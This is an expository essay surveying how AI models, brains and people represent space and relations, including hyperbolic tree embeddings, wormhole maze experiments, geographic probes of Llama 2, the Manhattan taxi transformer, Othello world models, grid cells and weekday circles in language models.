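Hyperbolic space comes much closer because the room around a point grows exponentially with distance. In the flat plane, a circle of radius $r$ has circumference $2\pi r$. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature $K=-1$, it has circumference $2\pi\sinh r$, which is roughly $\pi e^r$ for large $r$. A tree can also grow exponentially with depth. If every branch splits in two at each step, the twentieth level has 1,048,576 tips. A circle of radius 20 has a circumference of about 126 in the flat plane and about 1.5 billion in the hyperbolic plane.

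If the hub's spokes are drawn at 120° to each other in the flat plane, their tips are $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ times as far from each other as from the hub. In the tree, this ratio is exactly 2. In the hyperbolic plane, it is about 1.79 for spokes of length 1, 1.94 for length 5 and 1.99 for length 20. It never reaches 2, because a hyperbolic line segment, like a flat one, has only one midpoint, but it gets arbitrarily close as the spokes get longer. Rik Sarkar proved in 2011 that every finite tree, if scaled up enough, can be drawn in the hyperbolic plane with arbitrarily small proportional errors in its distances.

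*Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (Wu, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test for how tree-like a set of distances is. Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. For the hub and its tips, all three sums are 3. For the half-corrected list of towns they are 14, 10 and 8, so that list is not much like a tree, even though it is non-Euclidean. In a hyperbolic space the two largest sums can differ, but only up to a fixed limit, however far apart the points are. Any finite set of points has some largest gap between these sums, so for real data the gap matters only relative to the overall spread of the points.

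Hyperbolic space is most useful when there are few dimensions. In 2017, Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela placed about 82,000 English nouns, from "entity" down to particular kinds of animal and tool, in hyperbolic space. Five hyperbolic dimensions recovered the hierarchy far better than 200 flat ones. But when Sameer Bansal and Adrian Benton repeated the comparison in 2021, flat space did at least as well once it had 50 dimensions. This is consistent with theory. Jean Bourgain showed in 1986 that even with unlimited flat dimensions, the unavoidable error for a repeatedly splitting tree grows extremely slowly with the tree's depth.

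Squaring the distances avoids this problem. If the hub is at the origin and each spoke has its own axis, the tips are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The straight-line distance between two tips is $\sqrt2$, and its square is 2, which is the distance between them in the tree. The same method works for any finite tree, with one axis per branch. A network with thousands of dimensions can therefore store a small tree in flat space without error, provided that whatever reads the distances squares them. Someone who looked only at the unsquared distances would conclude that the tree was slightly wrong.

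### Two points that cannot be separated

A topology specifies which sets of points count as "open", and a neighbourhood of a point is any set that includes an open set containing that point. Every metric yields a topology, in which a set is open if, for each point in it, the set also contains every point within some positive distance of that point. Many different metrics yield the same topology, which is why stretching a map drawn on rubber changes its distances but not its topology.

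In a Hausdorff space, any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The usual example of a space that breaks this rule is the line with two origins. Gluing two copies of the number line together at every number except zero gives a single line with two zeros, $0_1$ and $0_2$. Any neighbourhood of either zero includes all the nonzero numbers within some small distance of it, so any neighbourhood of $0_1$ shares points with any neighbourhood of $0_2$. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on approaches both zeros.

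This can't happen among activations. Two different activations differ in at least one coordinate, so they are some positive distance $r$ apart. The balls of radius $r/2$ around them do not overlap, because a point inside both would be less than $r/2$ from each activation, and by the triangle inequality the activations would then be less than $r$ apart. Every curve or surface within activation space is Hausdorff for the same reason. The AI's printed maps, considered as patterns of ink on paper, would be Hausdorff too.

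A weaker topology could still enter in two places, the first of which is the subject matter. Suppose an AI had to represent something shaped like the line with two origins. As the input approaches zero, a continuous code has to approach the codes for both $0_1$ and $0_2$. Activation space is Hausdorff, so a sequence in it can't converge to two different points, and either the two zeros share a code or the code jumps there. Nearness between activations therefore can't represent this shape faithfully on its own, and the network would need some extra signal to tell the zeros apart.

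Non-Hausdorff spaces can also arise from how a system groups its states. Suppose a network computes a number and later layers respond only to whether it is above zero. They treat all positive numbers as one state, "yes", and all other numbers as another, "no". If we give these two states the quotient topology from the number line, they form a non-Hausdorff space. Any positive number stays positive after a small enough nudge, so "yes" has a neighbourhood that excludes "no". But zero counts as "no", and any nudge upwards makes it positive, so every neighbourhood of "no" includes "yes". This space is easy to understand because it describes a threshold.

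If Cappelen and Dever's "sub-Hausdorff" map is simply one that fails the Hausdorff condition, some candidates are ordinary. One is a chart that records only that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, where the smallest neighbourhood of each place is the place itself plus everything inside it. Every neighbourhood of France then includes Paris, so the two points lack the disjoint neighbourhoods that the Hausdorff condition requires. A space with finitely many points is Hausdorff only if every point is a neighbourhood of itself, in which case the topology carries no information about which points are near which. Any finite map whose topology does carry such information is therefore non-Hausdorff. Much stranger spaces also fail the condition, but the failure alone doesn't make a map hard to read.

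### Poincaré's dictionary

Hyperbolic geometry has gone through something like translation already. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the mathematician Henri Poincaré gave a dictionary for turning statements of hyperbolic geometry into statements of ordinary geometry. His version was three-dimensional. In two dimensions, it takes the part of a page above a horizontal baseline and reads as follows:

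| Hyperbolic term | Ordinary translation |
|---|---|
| Plane | The part of the page above the baseline |
| Straight line | A semicircle centred on the baseline, or a vertical ray rising from it |
| Angle | The ordinary angle between the curves |
| Distance between two points on a vertical ray | The logarithm of the ratio of their heights |

For two points anywhere above the baseline, at $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, the distance $d$ satisfies

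$$\cosh d = 1+\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2}{2y_1y_2}.$$

In hyperbolic geometry, many straight lines through a point beside a given line never meet that line, whereas Euclidean geometry allows only one. We can check this with an example in the half-plane model, where straight lines are drawn as vertical rays and as semicircles centred on the horizontal axis. Let the given line be the vertical ray above 0, and take the point 2 units to the right of it and 1 unit up. The semicircle centred at 2 with radius 1 and the semicircle centred at 3 with radius $\sqrt2$ both pass through this point. The first spans 1 to 3 on the axis and the second spans about 1.6 to 4.4, so neither touches the ray.

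Anyone with the dictionary can translate each statement about hyperbolic lines and distances into a Euclidean one and back without loss. Because this works for every theorem, any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would translate into a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. So hyperbolic geometry, which people most often have in mind when they say "non-Euclidean", is translatable.

Hyperbolic space is hard to picture even with the dictionary. Points at heights 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a vertical ray are equally spaced but don't look it on the page, so readers have to keep correcting for this. A full physical model isn't possible either, because David Hilbert proved in 1901 that no smooth surface in three-dimensional space has the intrinsic geometry of the entire hyperbolic plane. Translations also tend to be longer than the originals, so a three-line proof in one geometry may take a page in the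 other. Poincaré thought that which geometry feels familiar depends largely on upbringing. He described an imaginary world in which everything shrinks as it moves outwards, and whose inhabitants would find hyperbolic geometry the natural choice.

Two further limits of Poincaré's dictionary matter more for alien maps. First, Poincaré knew both geometries before he wrote it, whereas someone facing an AI's map would have to work out the map's geometry before writing one. Second, the dictionary covers only geometrical terms, so a reader could use it to learn that two marks are 3 units apart, but not whether the marks stand for towns, or whether their closeness is spatial, political or a mixture of the two.

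### Walking through wormholes

Psychologists have put people into non-Euclidean surroundings to see how they cope. The best-known experiments are in *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017). Participants wore headsets and walked around a virtual hedge maze, 11 metres square, with eight objects to remember. Twenty of them learned a maze with two "wormholes". Anyone who walked through one came out 6 or 10 metres away, turned by 90°, with no visible break. Another 19 learned the same maze without wormholes.

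The impossible maze was about as easy to learn as the ordinary one, taking 1.77 training trials per object against 1.61. When a wormhole offered a shorter route, people took it on 84% of trials, whereas the control group took the corresponding route on 28%. Then the hedges vanished and some participants had to walk straight from one object to another. The control group's average direction was about 4° off. The wormhole group's was 37° off, most of the way to the 45° expected if they thought the object was where the wormhole made it seem. They had walked correctly from the starting point to those same objects, so they were in effect treating one object as being in two places 6 metres apart, which breaks the rule that everything is at distance zero from itself.

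In a second experiment with 11 people, objects near wormholes swapped order with their neighbours in 66% of cases. Only one participant across both experiments noticed anything odd. Warren and colleagues concluded that people remember a "labelled graph", a network of places with rough path lengths and turning angles that need not fit together on any map.

Widdowson and Wang (2022), in *Human spatial learning strategies in wormhole virtual environments*, object that nobody knows what a Euclidean map of an impossible maze should look like. A programmer can build the same maze from different floor plans, with the wormholes in different places, and a walker couldn't tell them apart, yet the "correct" direction for a shortcut depends on the plan. Someone could also make a consistent flat map by misremembering some of the turns, and that map might put objects in the wrong order too. When Widdowson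 and Wang asked 29 people to draw maps of mazes like this, some mostly preserved the distances and others the angles. The choice of plan in the earlier experiments wasn't entirely arbitrary, because the participants had learned to walk from the starting point to each object without using a wormhole, but the objection still weakens the case against flat maps in general.

Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, constructed such a map. They listed the distances and turns that a walker would experience in the wormhole maze, then searched for the flat layout that best fit them all. This distorted map predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the labelled graph did. Its average error was about 15° in the first experiment, against 12° for the graph, and 2° in the second, against 6° for the graph. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison somewhat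 favoured the flat map, because the search found two layouts and they reported the one that matched the participants better. With only 10 or 11 people in each dataset, the tests could also have missed a modest difference.

More recent evidence favours flat maps, at least for simple spaces. In McAvan and McNamara's *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (2026), 64 people explored two virtual rooms side by side. For half of them, the rooms were impossibly large and overlapped by a metre, but none of that group noticed. When asked to arrange the objects on a map, they drew two nearly square rooms that didn't overlap, much like the ordinary layout they had never seen. Their average pointing error was 45°, against 17° for the control group, and it rose to 82° where the overlap reversed the true direction. The study also cites experiments in which people walked through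 curved virtual spaces and tended to point as though the ground were flat, even when they knew about the curvature.

People can nonetheless navigate without a correct map. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) found that participants could usually take the shortest route between remembered objects in impossible mazes, although an earlier study had found large errors when people pointed in such mazes. In *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, Peer, Brunec and colleagues suggest that one person may have both maps and graphs and use whichever suits the task. If so, the wormhole results and the overlapping-room results needn't conflict.

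In these experiments, people found their way around impossible mazes without noticing that anything was wrong, and then drew them incorrectly. This shows that people can use a space without recognising its geometry, but it leaves open whether human spatial memory is ever non-Euclidean.

### Hyperbolic codes in the rat brain

A flat environment can also have a non-Euclidean representation. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, that fire when an animal is in particular locations. Zhang, Rich and colleagues (2022) report in *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience* that the activity of these cells in rats fits hyperbolic rather than Euclidean geometry.

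Large and small place fields may form something like a tree. A cell with a large field sits above the cells whose smaller fields lie within it, as a country sits above its cities. Two dimensions give a field's location and a third gives its size, so the expected result is a three-dimensional hyperbolic space.

To test this, the team treated each neuron as a point and measured how strongly the activity of each pair was correlated. They joined the most strongly correlated pair, then the next, and counted the holes that appeared and filled in as the network grew. These counts form "Betti curves", which depend only on how the correlations rank. The team compared them with curves from points scattered at random in Euclidean and hyperbolic spaces. The data included 113 cells from three rats on a 48-metre track, 77 cells from two sessions on shorter tracks and 274 cells from seven sessions in square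 boxes. The curves from three-dimensional hyperbolic space matched the neural curves in all these data, and the match disappeared when the researchers shifted each neuron's activity in time to break the correlations. The radius of the hyperbolic space also grew with the logarithm of the time a rat had spent exploring.

A matching curve is indirect evidence, because something other than a hierarchy of place fields might produce it. *Integral Betti signature confirms the hyperbolic geometry* (2024) applies Betti curves to brain, climate and financial networks and reports hyperbolic geometry in all three, so the pattern isn't unique to spatial memory. Zhang and colleagues also relied on the sizes of place fields, which followed the exponential distribution expected from a hyperbolic arrangement. Strictly, that distribution is expected only when each cell has a single field, and cells often have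 several in larger environments. Other researchers have found that a log-normal distribution fits, which Zhang's team attributes partly to recordings that miss the smallest fields. Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, explain the variety of sizes and shapes with a simple random process. If they are right, a wide spread of sizes is weak evidence for a hierarchy.

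Wu and colleagues have since shown mathematically that exponentially distributed field sizes would make the distances between the population's responses to different places tree-like. They assume that distribution and one field per cell, so their result shows that the hyperbolic account is internally consistent but doesn't independently confirm it. An older proposal is that place cells don't record exact distances. *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* reports that the cells kept their relative order and connections when the experimenters drastically changed the shape of a track, as stations do on a subway map.

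Even if the hyperbolic account is correct, it concerns the relations among the neurons. The rats were in an ordinary flat box, and Zhang and colleagues could work out each rat's position from the activity of a few dozen cells without using hyperbolic geometry. Their standard statistical decoder compared the current firing with each cell's typical firing in each part of the box.

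## Maps of real places inside trained networks

Geography is a convenient way to check whether a person would recognise what a network has learned about space, because language models learn about places only from text and researchers already know where the places are.

### Latitude and longitude in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a world map from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released that year. They collected the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, ran each name through the model and saved the activation $h$ at the name's last token. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

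$$\text{latitude} \approx w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_nh_n+c.$$

The probe was fitted on some of the places and tested on the others. For the largest model, its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.91, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The plotted predictions form a blurry but recognisable world map. The probe did nearly as well on places in the United States (0.86) and much worse on places in New York City (0.36), many of which are obscure. A more flexible, nonlinear probe raised the world score only to 0.93, so straight directions in activation space capture most of what either probe found.

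The probe was trained on human coordinates, so the map may come from the probe rather than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. The probe can assign "in Japan" a latitude of 36 and "in Norway" a latitude of 62, which places every Japanese town in the middle of Japan. The model would then encode only which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from its training data.

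Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, which would be 0.5 by chance. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the training data included no places in the country. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the correct direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises the conversion from those coordinates to ours, which would be comparable to a change of map projection.

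They also looked for evidence that the model uses this information. Some individual neurons in Llama 2 track location fairly well without any probe. When they fixed one such neuron's output at zero, the smallest model got worse at predicting the next word, and several of the worst cases were sentences where the correct word was "Europe". Holding a similar "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the model gave for a song, film or book. The neurons clearly affect the model's predictions, but a neuron that matters for predicting "Europe" might only encode a region.

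### What word associations already supply

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the map a probe can recover without a language model. A static word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged these lists over the words in each of Gurnee and Tegmark's place names and trained the same kind of probe on the averages, which gave an $R^2$ between 0.50 and 0.59. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. On the same places as the article vectors, the smallest Llama 2 model scored about 0.9, and its median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

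Most of Llama's advantage over the averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would score 0.96 or 0.97, better than Llama. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left out an entire continent, the probes did worse than if they had guessed that continent's average position every time. These results look a lot like what a list of each place's memberships, such as its country and continent, would produce.

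One of Barenholtz's checks suggests that Llama's activations also contain some local geography. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear method could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what remained. This probe ordered places within countries considerably better than a probe for the whole world, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The whole-world probe mostly fails to pick up this local information, presumably because getting the country right improves its score more.

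Even an excellent structural match with geography would not be enough to show that a model represents geography. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that structural matches are easy to find, because almost any structure matches something. A match with geography could also be a by-product of a match with something else, such as patterns of word use that happen to follow geography. The account Williams explores therefore also requires use, meaning that the match must help to explain the model's success at some task. The strict sense of "representation" has the same requirement. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, a November 2026 paper, reports signs of more spatially organised activations in a geographic captioning model, but its evidence comes from probes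 and clustering, which can't show that the model uses this organisation.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

A network trained on a single city allows a stricter test, because researchers can list every street and check every move. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with a compass direction. They took pickup and drop-off points from taxi records and generated routes between them. Each training example contained only the origin, the destination and a list of moves such as "N NW NE E", with no map or coordinates.

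Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move on each of three datasets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and 91 million random walks. The networks did very well by the usual measures. Their most probable move was legal almost every time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. A linear probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

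Vafa and colleagues then added a harder "compression" test. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination still ahead, the same sequences of moves are possible after both. The networks often treated such routes differently. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-route network scored 0.10.

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate routes for 6,400 pairs of places, then used an algorithm to reconstruct the map those routes implied. The algorithm started with the real intersections and added the streets the routes required, using real streets wherever it could. The result looked little like Manhattan. Some streets were labelled north-west but ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few random errors could produce these distortions, the researchers altered moves in correct routes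 at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

Detours caused the greatest practical problems. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's moves with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its moves replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced. That 74% fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

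Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. But a driver with a good map can also take impossible turns after losing track of the car's position, and a map reconstructed from those turns would be wrong. The comparison with random slips doesn't rule out this explanation, because mistakes from losing one's place may follow a pattern that random slips lack.

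### The street map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, settled much of this by examining activations inside the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. By comparing a new activation with these averages, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

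They then tested whether the network uses these directions. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activation and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that was right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when they used random intersections instead. This partly meets Williams's condition.

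The network also encodes which streets connect the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, fed in a legal move and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of the streets and in the top five for 93%. A separate circular pattern works as a compass by encoding the bearing of the destination. Holding the compass at north made the taxi head north. Removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

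In this map, intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar directions in activation space, and physical distance matters less. Two corners far apart in Manhattan may be neighbours in the map because a taxi can leave both only to the north or east. This is a mild, real case of what Cappelen and Dever imagined, a map-maker who merges several relations into one kind of closeness. But the map's content is still an ordinary street plan. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe on 80% of the intersections, and it predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.988. They note that they haven't shown that the network uses these coordinates.

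Superposition also explains many of the impossible turns. Directions for thousands of intersections share a small part of activation space, so the signal for one partly activates others. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while those in the reconstruction test began 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, with the destination still distant, the signal for the true position weakens, and another intersection's signal can become stronger. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but impossible at the true one. Often the move is legal at both, because the intersections it confuses tend to have the same exits.

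As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move:

| Test of the random-walk network | Unaided | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success under adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The strange reconstructed map was therefore poor evidence about the random-walk network's internal map. The repair is incomplete, though, because more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The original verdict is also better supported for the network trained on shortest routes, where the same decoding method reached 90% accuracy for only 13% of the intersections, even though the compass worked. A network trained only on efficient routes may be able to navigate using just direction and knowledge of common routes. Vafa and colleagues found something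 similar in networks trained on Othello. A network trained on random games still performed well under forced changes of move, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Better training helps too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer then completed 85% of its routes validly when three quarters of its moves were replaced at random. A network also trained to predict its own next activation completed 95%, and its reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly local errors. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training networks to predict several moves at once improved compression and robustness to detours on the shortest-route data.

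### Mine and yours

Researchers had earlier looked for the wrong map in a network trained on Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues probed the network for black and white tiles. Their linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong, while their nonlinear probes got only about 2% wrong, which suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then trained linear probes to tell whether each tile belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes were almost always right.

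A little algebra shows why the choice of question made such a difference. Let $s$ be 1 if a tile belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The tile is black when $s$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the network has one direction for $s$ and another for $t$. A linear probe for colour would have to find numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $as+bt+c$ is positive for black tiles and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

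$$a+b+c>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+c>0,$$

which add up to $2c>0$. The two white cases require

$$a-b+c<0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+c<0,$$

which add up to $2c<0$. No such probe exists, even though both ingredients are there in the simplest possible form.

"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than colours do. The network predicts moves for both sides, and a legal move in Othello traps the opponent's tiles between the player's own. In these terms the rule is the same for both players, whereas a network that used colours would need two versions. People easily understand the idea of "my tiles", but the researchers had initially labelled the board by colour, as a spectator would.

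Researchers won't always find a straight line by changing what they look for. *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve, in the same order as the positions. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly along the slope. Moving the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump. The curve is an unfamiliar way to store a position, but anyone who has found it can tell where the car is from where the activation lies along it.

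### Planets and invented tasks

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues argued against relying on probes, partly because a probe's result can depend on whether it labels Othello pieces as "black" or as "mine". They proposed testing how a network generalises from a small amount of new data instead. For Othello, they gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on a few examples and checked its answers on other games. A network that works from the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position.

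The transformer trained on Othello did poorly at treating identical boards alike. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as a transformer with no Othello training. In a simpler problem, where an agent moves left or right along a short line, scores were high when the line had only two positions but fell as the researchers added more. The networks tended to group states that had the same legal next moves. Othello networks trained to output the whole board often produced wrong boards that still allowed the right set of moves.

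This resembles the way the taxi network grouped Manhattan corners by their exits, and that case suggests a less pessimistic interpretation. Within those groups, the network also had a distinct direction for nearly every corner. A test based on brief retraining measures which distinctions a network most readily extends to a new task, so it can miss others that the network still uses in its original task.

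In the follow-up, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the next position with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The results did not match Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one group of solar systems, the best match was a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and the formula was different for each group. Someone who saw only these formulas might think the network had learned laws of physics unknown to humans.

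Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer a more mundane explanation. The planetary network received positions as tokens, with each axis cut into 7,000 bins. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear probe for the coordinates reached an $R^2$ of 0.86, and points from a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate map, a network can't compute distances well, let alone a force that depends on them.

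Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on continuous coordinates, using a simplified version of the problem. The activations of networks given the previous 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$), which fits Kepler's description of orbital shapes but still not Newton's later explanation of them. Networks given only the last two positions encoded the force instead ($R^2\approx0.999$). This evidence is correlational, since it comes from probes alone. The networks given 100 positions made better predictions than those given two, even though they did not arrive at Newton's forces.

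### Grid-like units

Rats and other mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points across the floor as the animal moves around. A single cell is a poor guide to position because it fires in many places, but several cells with different spacings can together identify a position. For example, suppose three groups of cells have patterns that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 metres along a corridor. At 17 metres, the animal is 2, 1 and 2 metres into the three cycles, a combination that next occurs 60 metres further on. People don't draw maps this way, but anyone who knows the spacings can easily read the code.

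In 2018, two teams reported similar patterns in artificial networks. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to track position in a simulated enclosure from speed and direction alone. Some units developed grid-like patterns whose shape depended on the enclosure's. Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trained a network to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells from an agent's movements. About a quarter of the units in one layer became grid-like, and an agent that used this network could take shortcuts to its goal. Both results encouraged the idea that any good system for tracking position would develop something like a grid code.

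Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this idea in 2022, after training thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on what the researchers trained the network to output. Simulated place cells with a particular width and pattern of inhibition around each peak could produce grids, while plain coordinates generally didn't. They argued that researchers who already knew about grid cells had in effect built the result into the training targets. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their earlier mathematical theory had predicted which targets should yield grids, so the dependence was no surprise. Both sides accept that the choice of target matters. Many networks tracked position without grids, so the task alone doesn't force a network to use a grid code.

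## Circles, helices and trees: curved representations of relations

A grid code records an animal's position as a set of readings on repeating cycles. Language models use cycles and other curved shapes to represent relations that aren't spatial, such as the order of the weekdays or the sizes of numbers. Researchers call such a shape a manifold, meaning a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.

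### The weekday circle

Suppose a network places the seven days at equal intervals around a circle, starting with Monday at 0°. Neighbouring days are then 360/7, or about 51.4°, apart, and Wednesday is at 102.9°. Adding four days to Wednesday means rotating by about 205.7° to 308.6°, the position of Sunday. Friday plus five days comes to 462.9°, which is the same point on the circle as 102.9°, the position of Wednesday. On a straight line numbered from 0 to 6, Friday plus five days would land on 9, and the network would need a further step to turn 9 into 2, the number for Wednesday.

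In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To find features that don't split into simpler ones, they grouped SAE entries that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group represented together. A circle is such a feature because one coordinate of a point on it restricts the other to at most two values. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, might split, because knowing one reveals little about the other.

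To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama completed 29. On 144 similar prompts about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers, this pushed the models towards the other day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the model's answer changed with the point's angle around the circle.

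A model can represent weekdays and months as circles without being able to do arithmetic with them. GPT-2 has both circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, while guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

The points between two days on the circle might represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday.

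Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they encode the time of day. The shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also gave the model prompts to complete with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model encodes the time of day almost entirely outside the ring.

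Prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", don't fill the gaps either. The activation stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the shape as seven spokes. When they moved an activation steadily around the ring in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. An earlier team had reported smooth changes, but had steered near the output, where few layers remain to turn a gradual change into steps.

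The steps are weaker evidence than the tests with hours, because part of the effect came from the model's output scores for the names of the days. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently. For weekdays, reading the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday as midnight would be a mistake, like measuring distances on a subway map with a ruler.

### Numbers on a helix

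Numbers have no natural cycle, but language models represent them partly with cycles anyway. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

With a single period $T$, this is a helix, since the point goes round a circle while it moves steadily along a line. With four periods, it goes round four circles at different speeds. Adding two numbers then means adding their positions on each circle, as on a clock face. For 27 + 48, the circles work as follows:

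| Period | 27 | 48 | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 27 | 48 | 75 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough in theory, but 74 and 75 are only 3.6° apart on it. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and 180° apart on the circle with period 2, so the shorter cycles make the answer less sensitive to small errors.

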